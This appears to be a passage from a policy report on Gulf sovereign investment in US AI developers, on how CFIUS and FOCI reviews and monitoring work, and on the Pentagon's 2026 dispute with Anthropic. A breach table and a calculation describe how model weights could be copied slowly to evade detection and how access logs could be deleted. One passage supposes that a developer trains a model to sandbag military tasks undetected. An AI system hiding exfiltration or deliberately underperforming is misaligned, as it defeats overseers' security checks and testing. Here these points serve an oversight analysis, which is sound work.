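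Under that contract, G42 would have bought more than 22 million Cerebras shares at about $15 each. When Cerebras went public in May 2026 at $185 a share, those shares would have been worth over $4 billion. Neither company has publicly explained why the purchase fell through, so it isn't clear that CFIUS stopped it.

It is also unclear whether G42 kept its original 1 percent stake in Cerebras. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Cerebras' new filing no longer listed G42 among its investors, but could not learn why. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) treated this as a divestment. Yet when Cerebras went public, Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO* reported that G42 would make a large paper profit on the same stake. The prospectus does not settle this, because its list of large shareholders starts at 5 percent.

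Cerebras got 86 percent of its 2025 revenue from two UAE customers, according to EnterpriseAM. G42 provided 24 percent and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi provided 62 percent, together about $440 million. An investor that buys most of a company's products can influence it even without voting rights, since losing the customer could ruin the company. The CFIUS review left this commercial relationship intact, and nothing in the public record suggests that CFIUS tried to change it.

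G42 also did not need shares or an export license to use the chips. According to the 2024 prospectus, all the systems it had ordered were in the United States or would be installed there, so none would be exported. G42 could use them remotely from Abu Dhabi while CFIUS was still considering whether it could own a small part of the company that made them.

### The stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

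No CFIUS filing, clearance or condition appears to be public for MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for the Qatari fund QIA's stakes in Anthropic and xAI, or for the Saudi company Humain's stake in xAI. This is only weak evidence that CFIUS did nothing, because the law keeps filings secret. The Cerebras review became public mainly because the company had to describe it to prospective investors.

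Three explanations are plausible. The funds may have invested passively, without getting a board seat, a board observer or access to technical information, in which case CFIUS probably had no jurisdiction. They may have filed and received clearance in secret, with or without conditions. Or they may have received rights that made a deal reviewable and chosen not to file, which is lawful unless filing is mandatory.

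Even the administration's critics have not identified a decision on these stakes. Senate Banking Democrats list ten government actions since January 2025 that they say benefited the UAE. The list includes the Cerebras clearance and MGX's 15 percent stake in TikTok's US business, but no CFIUS case about MGX's investments in AI developers.

TikTok is the only large MGX investment where the government's position is public. The administration accepted MGX there, which suggests that it would not object to a passive stake in an AI developer, but a social media company's user data and an AI developer's model weights pose different risks.

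### Why the source of the money matters

Most of the specific worries about Gulf capital involve the funds' Chinese partners, and the most serious allegations concern G42. According to Senate Banking Democrats, who rely largely on press reports, US intelligence found that G42 had supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles. The Democrats also say G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, built close relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI.

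These allegations are about G42. MGX is a separate company, but G42 co-founded it, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both. He is also a brother of the UAE's president, according to Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that’s funding AI while trying to save TikTok*. CFIUS often limits what an investor may share with related companies. Such a limit works badly when the same person runs the investor, the related company and the country's national security policy, because Sheikh Tahnoon would still know as national security adviser what he learned as chairman of MGX. The only reliable protection is to keep sensitive information from reaching the fund at all.

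Another problem is that MGX holds stakes in three rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It has an innocent reason to hold all three, since nobody knows which developer will do best. But if it received technical briefings, it could compare their research and favor one of them in the next funding round. If it received only financial reports, it could compare their costs and revenue but would learn little about how they train models.

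MGX also invests in the data centers that AI developers depend on. It is a partner in Stargate, the $500 billion project to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI. In October 2025 it joined Nvidia, Microsoft, BlackRock and xAI in a $40 billion deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, which operates across North and South America. A developer in a dispute with MGX as a shareholder might therefore also depend on it as a part owner of its data center.

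Data centers in the Gulf worry officials because whoever controls the building may be able to access the model weights. Biden administration officials also feared that China might use Emirati data centers to develop weapons. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy 35,000.

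Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those models run on the local machines, copies of their weights are already in the country, under Microsoft's protection. Blocking MGX from buying shares would not remove those copies. Export licenses, cloud contracts and computer security matter more to the risk to those weights than who owns shares.

### The argument for taking the money

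The simplest argument for accepting Gulf capital is that AI developers need more money than most investors can provide. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing in mid-2026, according to Semafor. Gulf states have very large funds, want to depend less on oil and are willing to take risks. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist quoted by Newsio, expected other investors to accept MGX readily because they are used to sovereign wealth funds.

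In July 2025, Wired published a leaked message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to staff why the company had decided to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without that money. He wanted the investors to have a purely financial role.

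Anthropic had earlier rejected Gulf money on moral and security grounds, according to Semafor, so critics could fairly accuse it of dropping a principle once keeping it became expensive. Any other developer could also make Amodei's argument equally well. If Anthropic refuses and OpenAI accepts, the Gulf funds still get their stake in a leading developer and Anthropic falls behind. A government rule would avoid this problem because it would apply to every developer, which is a reason to have CFIUS, rather than each company, decide which investors are acceptable.

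The Trump administration presents Gulf investment as a benefit of alliances. In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, including in data centers, chips and energy. Supporters add that a Gulf state shut out of American AI would turn to China, an argument the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead made to CNBC.

Moorhead's point supports selling chips and AI services to the Gulf better than it supports selling shares, because a country can use American technology without owning part of the company that develops it. Still, a state that owns billions of dollars of OpenAI and Anthropic stock would lose money if Chinese developers overtook those companies, which gives it some reason to protect their secrets.

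Access to American technology can also be a bargaining tool. G42 reduced its Chinese investments when it wanted American chips and Microsoft's money. The two sides dispute whether that was a real break with China or a transfer to a sister company. After a company announces a one-time sale, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the old relationships continue.

### The charge of a conflict of interest

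The sharpest criticism is that the President's family has done business with people whose investments his administration reviews. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now a presidential envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly bought 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite reports that the Trump family's companies initially received at least $187 million, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

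In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's new stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The company that issues it takes in a dollar for each token, invests the dollars and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. The senators cite a Bloomberg estimate that about $30 million of that would go to the Trump family.

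The senators argue that later government actions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. They cite the Cerebras clearance, the chip approvals, and the Known Investor Program, which the UAE had lobbied for and the Treasury announced within a week of the stablecoin deal. In October 2025 Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao. The White House denies any conflict of interest and says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

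The sequence of events does not prove that anyone traded a policy for a payment, and several of the decisions have ordinary explanations. The Known Investor Program is meant for investors from many countries, and the repeal of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule helped dozens of countries. CFIUS began its Cerebras review under Biden and cleared the deal only after G42 agreed to give up its voting rights. The senators are political opponents of the President and have no access to the CFIUS files.

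The payments are a serious problem even if they influenced nothing. The President has the final say over foreign investments, and CFIUS answers to his appointees. If CFIUS cleared MGX's stakes in AI developers for good reasons, it could not publish those reasons to reassure the public, and if it never reviewed the stakes, the public could not find out why.

Tusk warned that MGX's reputation for being close to Trump could become a liability if a Democrat won the presidency. A deal the parties never filed has no safe harbor, so a later administration could reopen it. A developer that expects to keep MGX as an investor into the 2030s might be wise to file voluntarily now, even if its lawyers think the stake is probably outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. If CFIUS rejected the filing for lack of jurisdiction, that answer would also be useful.

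### Influence without rights

FOCI mitigation and CFIUS review mostly deal with rights, such as votes, board seats and access to information. An investor can also have influence because a company hopes it will invest again. In his leaked message, Amodei worried that hoping for future rounds would give Gulf investors some soft power, which they might use to press for things Anthropic did not want, such as large data centers in the region. He proposed taking what money Anthropic could get without promising such things, and refusing if the investors asked for more.

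Suppose Company A will need $3 billion from investors next year. A Gulf fund supplied $1 billion of the $2 billion in its last round. The fund has given up its board observer and holds only non-voting shares. Over dinner, the fund's manager tells Company A's chief executive that the fund is deciding how much to invest in the spring, and that it would like Company A to train its next model in the Gulf. The manager has not demanded anything and there is no signed agreement, but Company A's directors now know that refusing could leave the company $1 billion short.

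| Source of the fund's influence | Would FOCI review cover it? | Would CFIUS review cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A director or board observer | Yes | Yes, if Company A is a TID US business |
| Large purchases from Company A | Yes, the SF 328 asks about major foreign customers | Not by themselves |
| A written promise to invest again on certain conditions | Yes, as an agreement with a foreign person | Probably, if the conditions give the fund control or one of the listed rights |
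| Company A's hope that the fund will invest again | Perhaps, under the form's last question about other foreign influence | Almost never |

FOCI review is better suited to this problem, since DCSA can consider any kind of foreign power over a cleared company. But DCSA would have to learn about the conversation, and it would be concerned only with classified work. CFIUS could act in an extreme case, because its definition of control includes informal power to decide important matters. An investor whose refusal to invest would bankrupt a company might have such power, but one that supplies a third of the next round probably doesn't.

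There is little public evidence on how often this happens. Anthropic's change of policy between 2024 and 2025 suggests that needing money can change which investors a developer accepts. It does not show that the investors then changed what Anthropic did, and there is no clear public example of that at any leading developer. Such private pressure would be hard to detect, though, and a director might give in to it without the investor asking for anything.

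The developers also have bargaining power. Anthropic had so many investors in its May 2026 round that it could probably have replaced any one of them. Gulf funds want shares in the leading developers and risk losing their place if they make demands. A smaller developer with one rich backer is in a weaker position, as Cerebras was when G42 provided nearly all its revenue.

To assess this influence, an official could ask Company A how many months it could operate if the fund refused to invest again, how much of the next round it expected the fund to supply, and who else had offered money. A stock market listing would usually reduce the dependence, because the company could then sell shares to the public, as Cerebras did to raise $5.5 billion. If other investors were ready to supply the missing billion, Company A's chief executive could turn down the fund's manager and build the data center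 in Ohio.

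## Monitoring, penalties and court challenges

DCSA and CFIUS both rely heavily on companies to report their own compliance failures. DCSA is supposed to inspect companies under FOCI mitigation every year, while CFIUS visits only a small share of the companies under its conditions. CFIUS can impose large fines, whereas DCSA's main sanction is to take away a company's clearance.

### How DCSA checks a cleared company

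A company under a FOCI mitigation agreement reports to DCSA every year. DCSA also meets with the company's government security committee at least annually to discuss breaches and terms that are not working. In the yearly security review, DCSA staff visit the company, interview employees and check how it protects classified information.

An annual report depends on the honesty of the people who write it, and BAE's American subsidiary withheld audit reports from the government for two years. A security review can find technical faults, such as a former employee's account that still works, but is less likely to reveal that a foreign owner privately pressed the chief executive to change a product.

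In 2005 GAO found that DCSA's predecessor did not systematically collect and analyze information about contractors' foreign business dealings, so it could not be sure its oversight was sufficient. The SF 328 now covers more of this information, and DCSA has since added headquarters staff.

When DCSA finds a breach, it normally tells the company to correct it. If the problem is serious, DCSA can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts until it fixes the problem. DCSA can also revoke the clearance. It has few options between demanding corrections and taking a step that could make the company lose most of its classified business.

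### How CFIUS monitors its agreements

The Treasury assigns at least one agency to monitor each CFIUS agreement, and since 2019 it has also assigned itself to every new one. The number of active agreements grew from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, according to GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024). The Defense Department and the Treasury monitored the most agreements.

People whom the company employs or pays do much of the daily monitoring. A security officer makes sure staff follow the agreement, and a security director watches the board's decisions. An outside auditor checks compliance over a set period, while an outside monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the agencies. The company pays both, but the agencies can reject a candidate.

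Of the 19 mitigation agreements GAO reviewed, 17 required the company to appoint qualified compliance staff, 16 let officials enter and inspect its premises, 11 required specific security policies, and 8 required an outside auditor or monitor. These findings can't be generalized to all agreements.

Before a site visit, officials agree on an agenda with the company. During the visit, they interview executives and ordinary staff, examine records, and test who can enter rooms and access computer systems. They may bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists. To inspect an AI developer, they would need people who understand how it stores and copies model weights.

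GAO also found that CFIUS had no written, committee-wide process for deciding how to respond to violations. Officials said this had made some violations harder to deal with. The Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff, but had based that figure on an estimate rather than a study of its needs.

The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations and had carried out three by mid-2025. CFIUS now considers every two years whether each agreement is still necessary. The Treasury has written down what its monitoring staff should achieve, and the member agencies meet twice a year to discuss staffing. But in April 2025 the enforcement process was still a draft that the other agencies had not yet agreed to, and the Treasury had not finished analyzing whether it had enough staff.

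### How often officials visit

Site visits fell by about half in 2025, although the number of agreements barely changed:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year end | 242 | 234 |
| Agreements and conditions ended | 25 | 23 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Official inquiries into unfiled deals | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested for unfiled deals | 12 | 9 |

At the 2025 rate of 40 visits for 234 agreements, officials would visit a company under an average agreement about once every six years. At the 2024 rate, they would visit about once every three years. About a tenth of agreements end each year, which suggests that a typical agreement lasts around ten years. At the 2025 rate, officials would visit the company once or twice in that time.

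How often officials visit a company varies widely around the average. They choose which companies to visit partly by the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's record, so they may visit one company every year and another never. A leading AI developer with a Gulf investor would probably be a high priority. Officials also hold virtual reviews and read reports from auditors and monitors.

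Kirkland & Ellis attributes the drop in visits mainly to the lapses in government funding and warns against treating one year as a trend. Still, the lapses show that monitoring can weaken for reasons unrelated to any company's behavior. An investor's access to a developer's systems continues during a shutdown.

### Finding deals that nobody filed

CFIUS looks for unfiled deals in news reports, commercial databases, intelligence and tips from the public. CFIUS says it identified thousands of possible cases in 2025. It examined 90 more closely, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. In two more cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request. About one inquiry in six led to a filing.

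A tip from the public alerted CFIUS to an unfiled deal that the president prohibited in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

In 2025, CFIUS formally found two violations of the mandatory filing rules and was still investigating other possible violations that companies had reported themselves. The total number of companies that broke the rules is unknown, because CFIUS can count only the cases it discovers.

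CFIUS is unlikely to miss a large Gulf investment in a leading AI developer, since the companies usually announce it. The terms are harder to discover. A press release may name the fund and the size of the round but omit a side letter that promises technical briefings. CFIUS can demand such information under its November 2024 rule, which Dechert describes, but it first needs a reason to ask. It could fail to notice a small investment made through a chain of offshore funds, like some of those in SpaceX.

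### Fines and the T-Mobile case

In 2023, CFIUS imposed four penalties for breaches of agreements, twice as many as in its entire earlier history. Its 2024 report described five more, four for breaches and one for false statements in a filing. It has disclosed no penalties for 2025.

The largest known penalty is the $60 million that T-Mobile paid for breaking an agreement it signed with CFIUS in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls the American mobile carrier. Between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS announced the penalty in August 2024.

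T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the problems affected data from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data never left the law enforcement community. CFIUS did not publicly accuse Deutsche Telekom of obtaining the data. An AI developer could likewise be fined for poor security or a late report even if its foreign investor did nothing wrong.

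The $60 million penalty was less than 0.1 percent of T-Mobile's annual revenue. In mid-2026, Anthropic was spending about that much on computing every day and a half. The fine alone might not deter a company of that size, but the publicity and the risk of tougher treatment in its next CFIUS case could.

A rule that took effect in December 2024 raised the basic maximum fine from $250,000 to $5 million per violation. For some violations, the maximum is the value of the deal or of the party's stake, if that is greater, according to *CFIUS Annual Report For 2023 Highlights Increasing Focus on Compliance and Enforcement*, which described the rule when the Treasury proposed it. An investor with a $2 billion stake could therefore be fined up to $2 billion for a serious breach.

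CFIUS can also negotiate a plan to correct the breach, require the company to file its future deals for up to five years, or seek a court order. A Gulf fund that has held its shares for years might fear losing the safe harbor more than a fine, because a new review could end in a forced sale.

### The order to sell Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems makes processors and software that control large video walls, including some in military command centers. Suirui, a Beijing video conferencing company, bought it in 2020 for $7.5 million and did not notify CFIUS. According to The Wire China, a person familiar with the matter said Suirui thought the deal was too small to justify the cost of filing.

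CFIUS did not contact Jupiter until March 2024, and its first emails bounced because they went to a chief executive who had left. It then asked for a formal notice. Its concerns included China Mobile, a state-owned company that held 8.9 percent of Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. The Pentagon lists China Mobile as a Chinese military company.

CFIUS first offered conditions under which Suirui would have become a passive owner with limited access to Jupiter's products, data and systems, and independent auditors would have checked Jupiter's cybersecurity. Suirui and Jupiter rejected the terms and broke off talks in January 2025. On July 8 President Trump prohibited the purchase and gave Suirui 120 days to sell. A&O Shearman's *Jupiter/Suirui unwind* (2025) notes that the order also barred Suirui from Jupiter's nonpublic technology and required weekly compliance reports.

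CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026. According to court filings, Suirui turned down an offer of less than $10.5 million from NanoLumens, an American company. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect the Chinese government to approve a sale to an American buyer. NanoLumens' chief executive told The Wire China that the talks had been only exploratory.

On February 9, the Department of Justice (2026) sued to force Suirui to sell Jupiter. It was the first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under section 721, the law that gives CFIUS its authority. On May 26, Amir Ali, a federal judge in Washington, gave control of Jupiter to a receiver, an outside manager who answers to the court, though Suirui still owns the company.

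Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers three days later that it was operating as usual. But on June 17 the receiver reported that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July, according to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026). The judge had refused to pause the receivership, and Suirui and Jupiter had appealed. In September Kirkland & Ellis said the case was still being actively litigated.

The government achieved its most urgent aim, ending Suirui's control of Jupiter, but only six years after the purchase and more than two years after CFIUS first wrote to the company. An AI developer could train and replace several models while an investor disputed deadlines for that long.

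A sale would probably be easier at a leading AI developer than at Jupiter. A Gulf fund with a small stake could sell its shares to other investors while the company kept operating. Jupiter needed one buyer for the whole business, and the US and Chinese governments both wanted to influence the choice of buyer.

### What courts will review

Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to prohibit a deal and the findings behind it. The main exception is for due process claims. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process.

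The court held that before the government takes a company's property, it must tell the company about the proposed action, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply. The government may keep classified evidence secret. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, and Ralls and the government later settled.

CFIUS responded by sending companies letters that set out its concerns and, where possible, the unclassified information behind them. Suirui and Jupiter argued that they had received only a summary of the evidence. The Justice Department replied that the trial court could not consider that defense, because challenges to CFIUS actions must by law go to the appeals court.

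According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), Judge Ali rejected the government's argument, finding nothing in section 721 that prevents a company from raising constitutional defenses when the government sues it. But he accepted the government's letters, finding that they had disclosed both the concerns and the unclassified evidence and that the companies had had a chance to answer. The ruling was preliminary, and the final judgment or the appeal could change it.

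The judge examined whether the government needed a receiver immediately. He would not rely on the President's findings alone, but he did not require proof that Suirui had misused its position. It was enough that control of Jupiter could let Suirui compromise equipment in military systems. He rejected monitoring and reporting as alternatives because they would have left Suirui in charge.

If the President ordered a Gulf fund to sell its shares in an AI developer, the fund could demand the unclassified reasons and a chance to answer them, though it might learn very little if the evidence came mostly from intelligence reports. It could also argue that the order took its property without compensation. Suirui has raised this defense, and the court has not yet ruled on it. The fund could not ask a judge to weigh the danger of its ties to China against the benefits of its investment.

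A developer might find it easier to challenge a condition that CFIUS itself imposed, because the ban on judicial review mentions only the President's decisions and findings. But few companies are likely to try, because CFIUS could respond by recommending that the President prohibit the deal, and a prohibition would be almost impossible to overturn.

Courts offer even less help with clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that judges should normally leave such decisions to the executive branch. That case concerned an individual employee, but courts would probably defer in the same way if a company lost its clearance.

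### Breaches that leave a trace

Inspectors can find only what someone recorded or what is still there when they arrive. For an AI developer, that varies a good deal from one breach to another:

| Breach | What an inspector might find | Why it could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the model weights | Records of the file access and a large data transfer | The original file is still there, and an administrator may be able to delete the records |
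| An investor gets a forbidden technical briefing | A calendar entry, slides or a visitor log | The records may not show what people said |
| The investor's company shares a computing cluster with the developer | Accounts, network settings and bills | The company may separate the systems before a visit |
| The fund's observer passes on board papers | Emails or download records | The observer can photograph a screen or repeat the contents from memory |
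| The fund buys more shares | The shareholder register | Another fund may hold the shares on its behalf |

A shared cluster is probably the easiest to detect, because the connection lasts for months and many engineers know about it. Inspectors can compare the network with the diagram the company gave them. They would need detailed access records from the whole period to learn whether the investor's staff opened the developer's files.

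Copying a large model can also attract attention. If Company A's model has a trillion two-byte weights, the file is 2 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, and a good security system should notice the traffic. But a thief could spread the copying over 30 days at about 6 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one high-definition video stream.

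If one of the fund's companies runs the data center that holds the weights, the people who might copy the weights may also keep the access records. Company A should therefore send a copy of the records to a separate system that the operator cannot change, and keep them long enough for officials to inspect. If it deletes them after a year and officials visit once every six years, the inspectors will see records for only about a sixth of the time between visits.

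Conversations are the hardest to police. If Company A's chief executive explains a new training method to the fund's manager over dinner, no computer records it, and officials would probably find out only if someone told them. CFIUS could require a government-approved officer to attend every meeting with the fund, but the chief executive and the manager could still talk outside those meetings.

The Jupiter case shows how hard it can be to establish afterward what a foreign owner accessed. Jupiter's former head of sales told The Wire China that Suirui had obtained sales and code data after a change of chief executive. The company's director of operations said in a court declaration that Suirui had monitored Jupiter's finances but had not sought its technical data. A CFIUS official asked in court about a breach said she could not answer without revealing classified information.

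### Suspending a supplier the government needs

The threat to suspend a company is weak if the government cannot manage without it. In October 2025 a Jupiter manager told CFIUS that the Air Force had stopped buying the company's products because of Trump's order. According to the same manager's court declaration, part of the Defense Department bought Jupiter processors for a military installation in December, while Suirui still controlled the company, and again in March 2026. By then the Justice Department was arguing in court that Suirui's control put such systems at risk.

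The purchases do not prove that Jupiter was indispensable, because officials may have decided that its processors were safe on an isolated network. Jupiter was also small, with about 30 employees and, by its own estimate, a fifth of the market for video wall controllers. But if the military kept buying from a supplier this small, it would probably find it much harder to give up a model that thousands of its analysts used every day.

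Suppose Company A's military model has become part of an intelligence agency's daily work, and DCSA finds that the company's managers hid forbidden briefings they gave the Gulf fund. If DCSA invalidates the company's clearance, the agency that awarded the contract decides whether existing work may continue. It has a strong reason to allow it, because otherwise it would have to test another model, get it approved for classified networks and retrain its staff. Company A's managers know this, so they may not take the threat of invalidation seriously.

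The Defense Department can also be an inspector and a customer at the same time. It includes DCSA and monitors many CFIUS agreements. Almost half of the agreements it monitored at the end of 2022 were meant to secure its own supplies. An official who found a breach might have to recommend a penalty that would make a colleague's work harder.

The problem is smaller if the government can punish the investor without stopping the developer's work. CFIUS could fine the fund, remove its observer or seek an order requiring it to sell its shares, while the agency kept using the model. The T-Mobile fine left the phone network running. A receiver can keep a company operating while taking control from its owner, although Jupiter's shortage of cash shows the danger of waiting until the business is weak.

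When the developer itself is at fault, the government needs a penalty it can impose without disrupting its own work. It could bar Company A from new classified contracts while letting it maintain the existing model under closer supervision. It could also have a second developer's model tested and approved for the same work in advance. If the agency also had its own licensed copy of Company A's weights and staff who could run the model, it could suspend the company and keep using the model while it switched to the second developer's.

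## How much power over AI developers these tools give the state

FOCI mitigation and CFIUS review work fairly well for keeping foreign states away from an AI developer's technology. In some cases they also help the government make sure the company keeps supplying the military. They are of hardly any use to a government that wants to change the company's own decisions, such as which uses of its models it allows.

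| Aim | FOCI mitigation | CFIUS review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep foreign states out | Strong for classified work, but commercial models need extra terms | Strong if an investor gets control or one of the listed rights, but no power over ordinary cloud contracts |
| Secure continued supply | Can stop a foreign owner from interrupting supply, but cannot make the company sell | Can require a supply guarantee if the investor creates the risk |
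| Steer the company's decisions | Outside directors can object and vote, but seldom decide | Only if the decision affects a risk that the deal creates |

Foreign ownership mitigation and CFIUS review both depend on a foreign party having some power over the company. If a Gulf owner threatened to cut off the military's access to a model, DCSA could insist on a proxy agreement that took the decision away from the owner, but it would have no foreign influence to mitigate if the company's American managers made the same threat.

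Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS's work, said in June that the committee was examining AI closely, including the data centers and corporate structures around it (MLex, 2026). But neither CFIUS review nor foreign ownership mitigation covers American investors, however large. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's researchers reportedly took evidence of a weakness in the Fable 5 model to the White House shortly before the June 2026 export directive (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

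### What officials could ask for because of a small foreign stake

Suppose Company A needs $3 billion, and a Gulf fund will supply $1 billion of it in return for shares and a board observer seat. The parties file with CFIUS. During the review, an official remarks that the case would be easier if Company A dropped its ban on using its models for domestic surveillance.

The official has no legal basis for this request, because the fund's observer has no effect on the surveillance ban. Company A might still consider agreeing, since the talks are secret and a lawsuit would probably take longer than the funding round.

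Company A's alternatives limit what the official can get. It could withdraw the observer seat, which would probably avoid the review, or look for another investor. If it had to raise the same $1 billion by selling shares at a 10 percent discount, its existing shareholders would lose about $110 million. Company A would have no financial reason to accept a demand that cost more than that.

Officials would have more leverage over a company with only one willing investor. They would also have some leverage over a company if an earlier investment in it was never filed with CFIUS, though a forced sale would hurt the investor more than the company. The government's golden share in US Steel includes promises about jobs and factories, but the buyer in that deal wanted the whole company. No comparable bargain over a minority stake in an AI developer appears to be public, but CFIUS reviews are confidential,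 so one could easily go unnoticed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government tried to change an American developer's decisions without using FOCI or CFIUS. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

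On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and indispensable to the military.

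Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The company received the formal letter on March 4.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a war. He objected to the company's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and its leaders' questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. Yet on the morning of March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

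### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon made separate designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on March 9. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic 2026), section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 supply chain law, is broader because it also covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product's design.

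In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider orders on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found no reason to suspect sabotage. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the military and its contractors test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

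The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

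The government argues that the California ruling does not decide the other case because the two designations are "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

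The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

Manipulation is a more plausible risk for future models than for installed ones. A developer could train its next model to refuse certain military tasks, or to perform them badly in ways testers might miss. But any developer could do this, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the risk is a better argument for stricter testing than for excluding one company.

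### Could FOCI or CFIUS have served instead?

None of the reasons in Michael's memorandum, as the court describes it, involved a foreign investor. DCSA had already examined Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while the company's usage restrictions were in force.

Officials could have looked for a foreign connection. MGX and GIC, the Abu Dhabi and Singapore state investors, took part in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February, the month of the ultimatum. DCSA could have asked what rights they had received. If those rights amounted to FOCI and Anthropic refused to mitigate it, DCSA could have invalidated the clearance. That would have stopped new classified contracts, but it would not have removed Claude from unclassified systems or other agencies. It also would not have given the military the use of Claude without the two restrictions, as it wanted.

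Nor could an outside director under a security control agreement have made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms.

CFIUS could have reviewed the investments if they carried the rights that give it jurisdiction. A supply guarantee is the CFIUS condition closest to what the Pentagon wanted, but it would ordinarily require Anthropic to keep supplying Claude without determining how the military could use it. CFIUS would also have had trouble blaming the new investors for Anthropic's limits on military use, because Anthropic had imposed those limits well before the funding round.

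The Pentagon could more simply have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing rules, an alternative that Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* mentions. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Switching would have given the Pentagon a supplier willing to accept its terms, but would not have pressured Anthropic to change its own.

### Proposals to extend the tools

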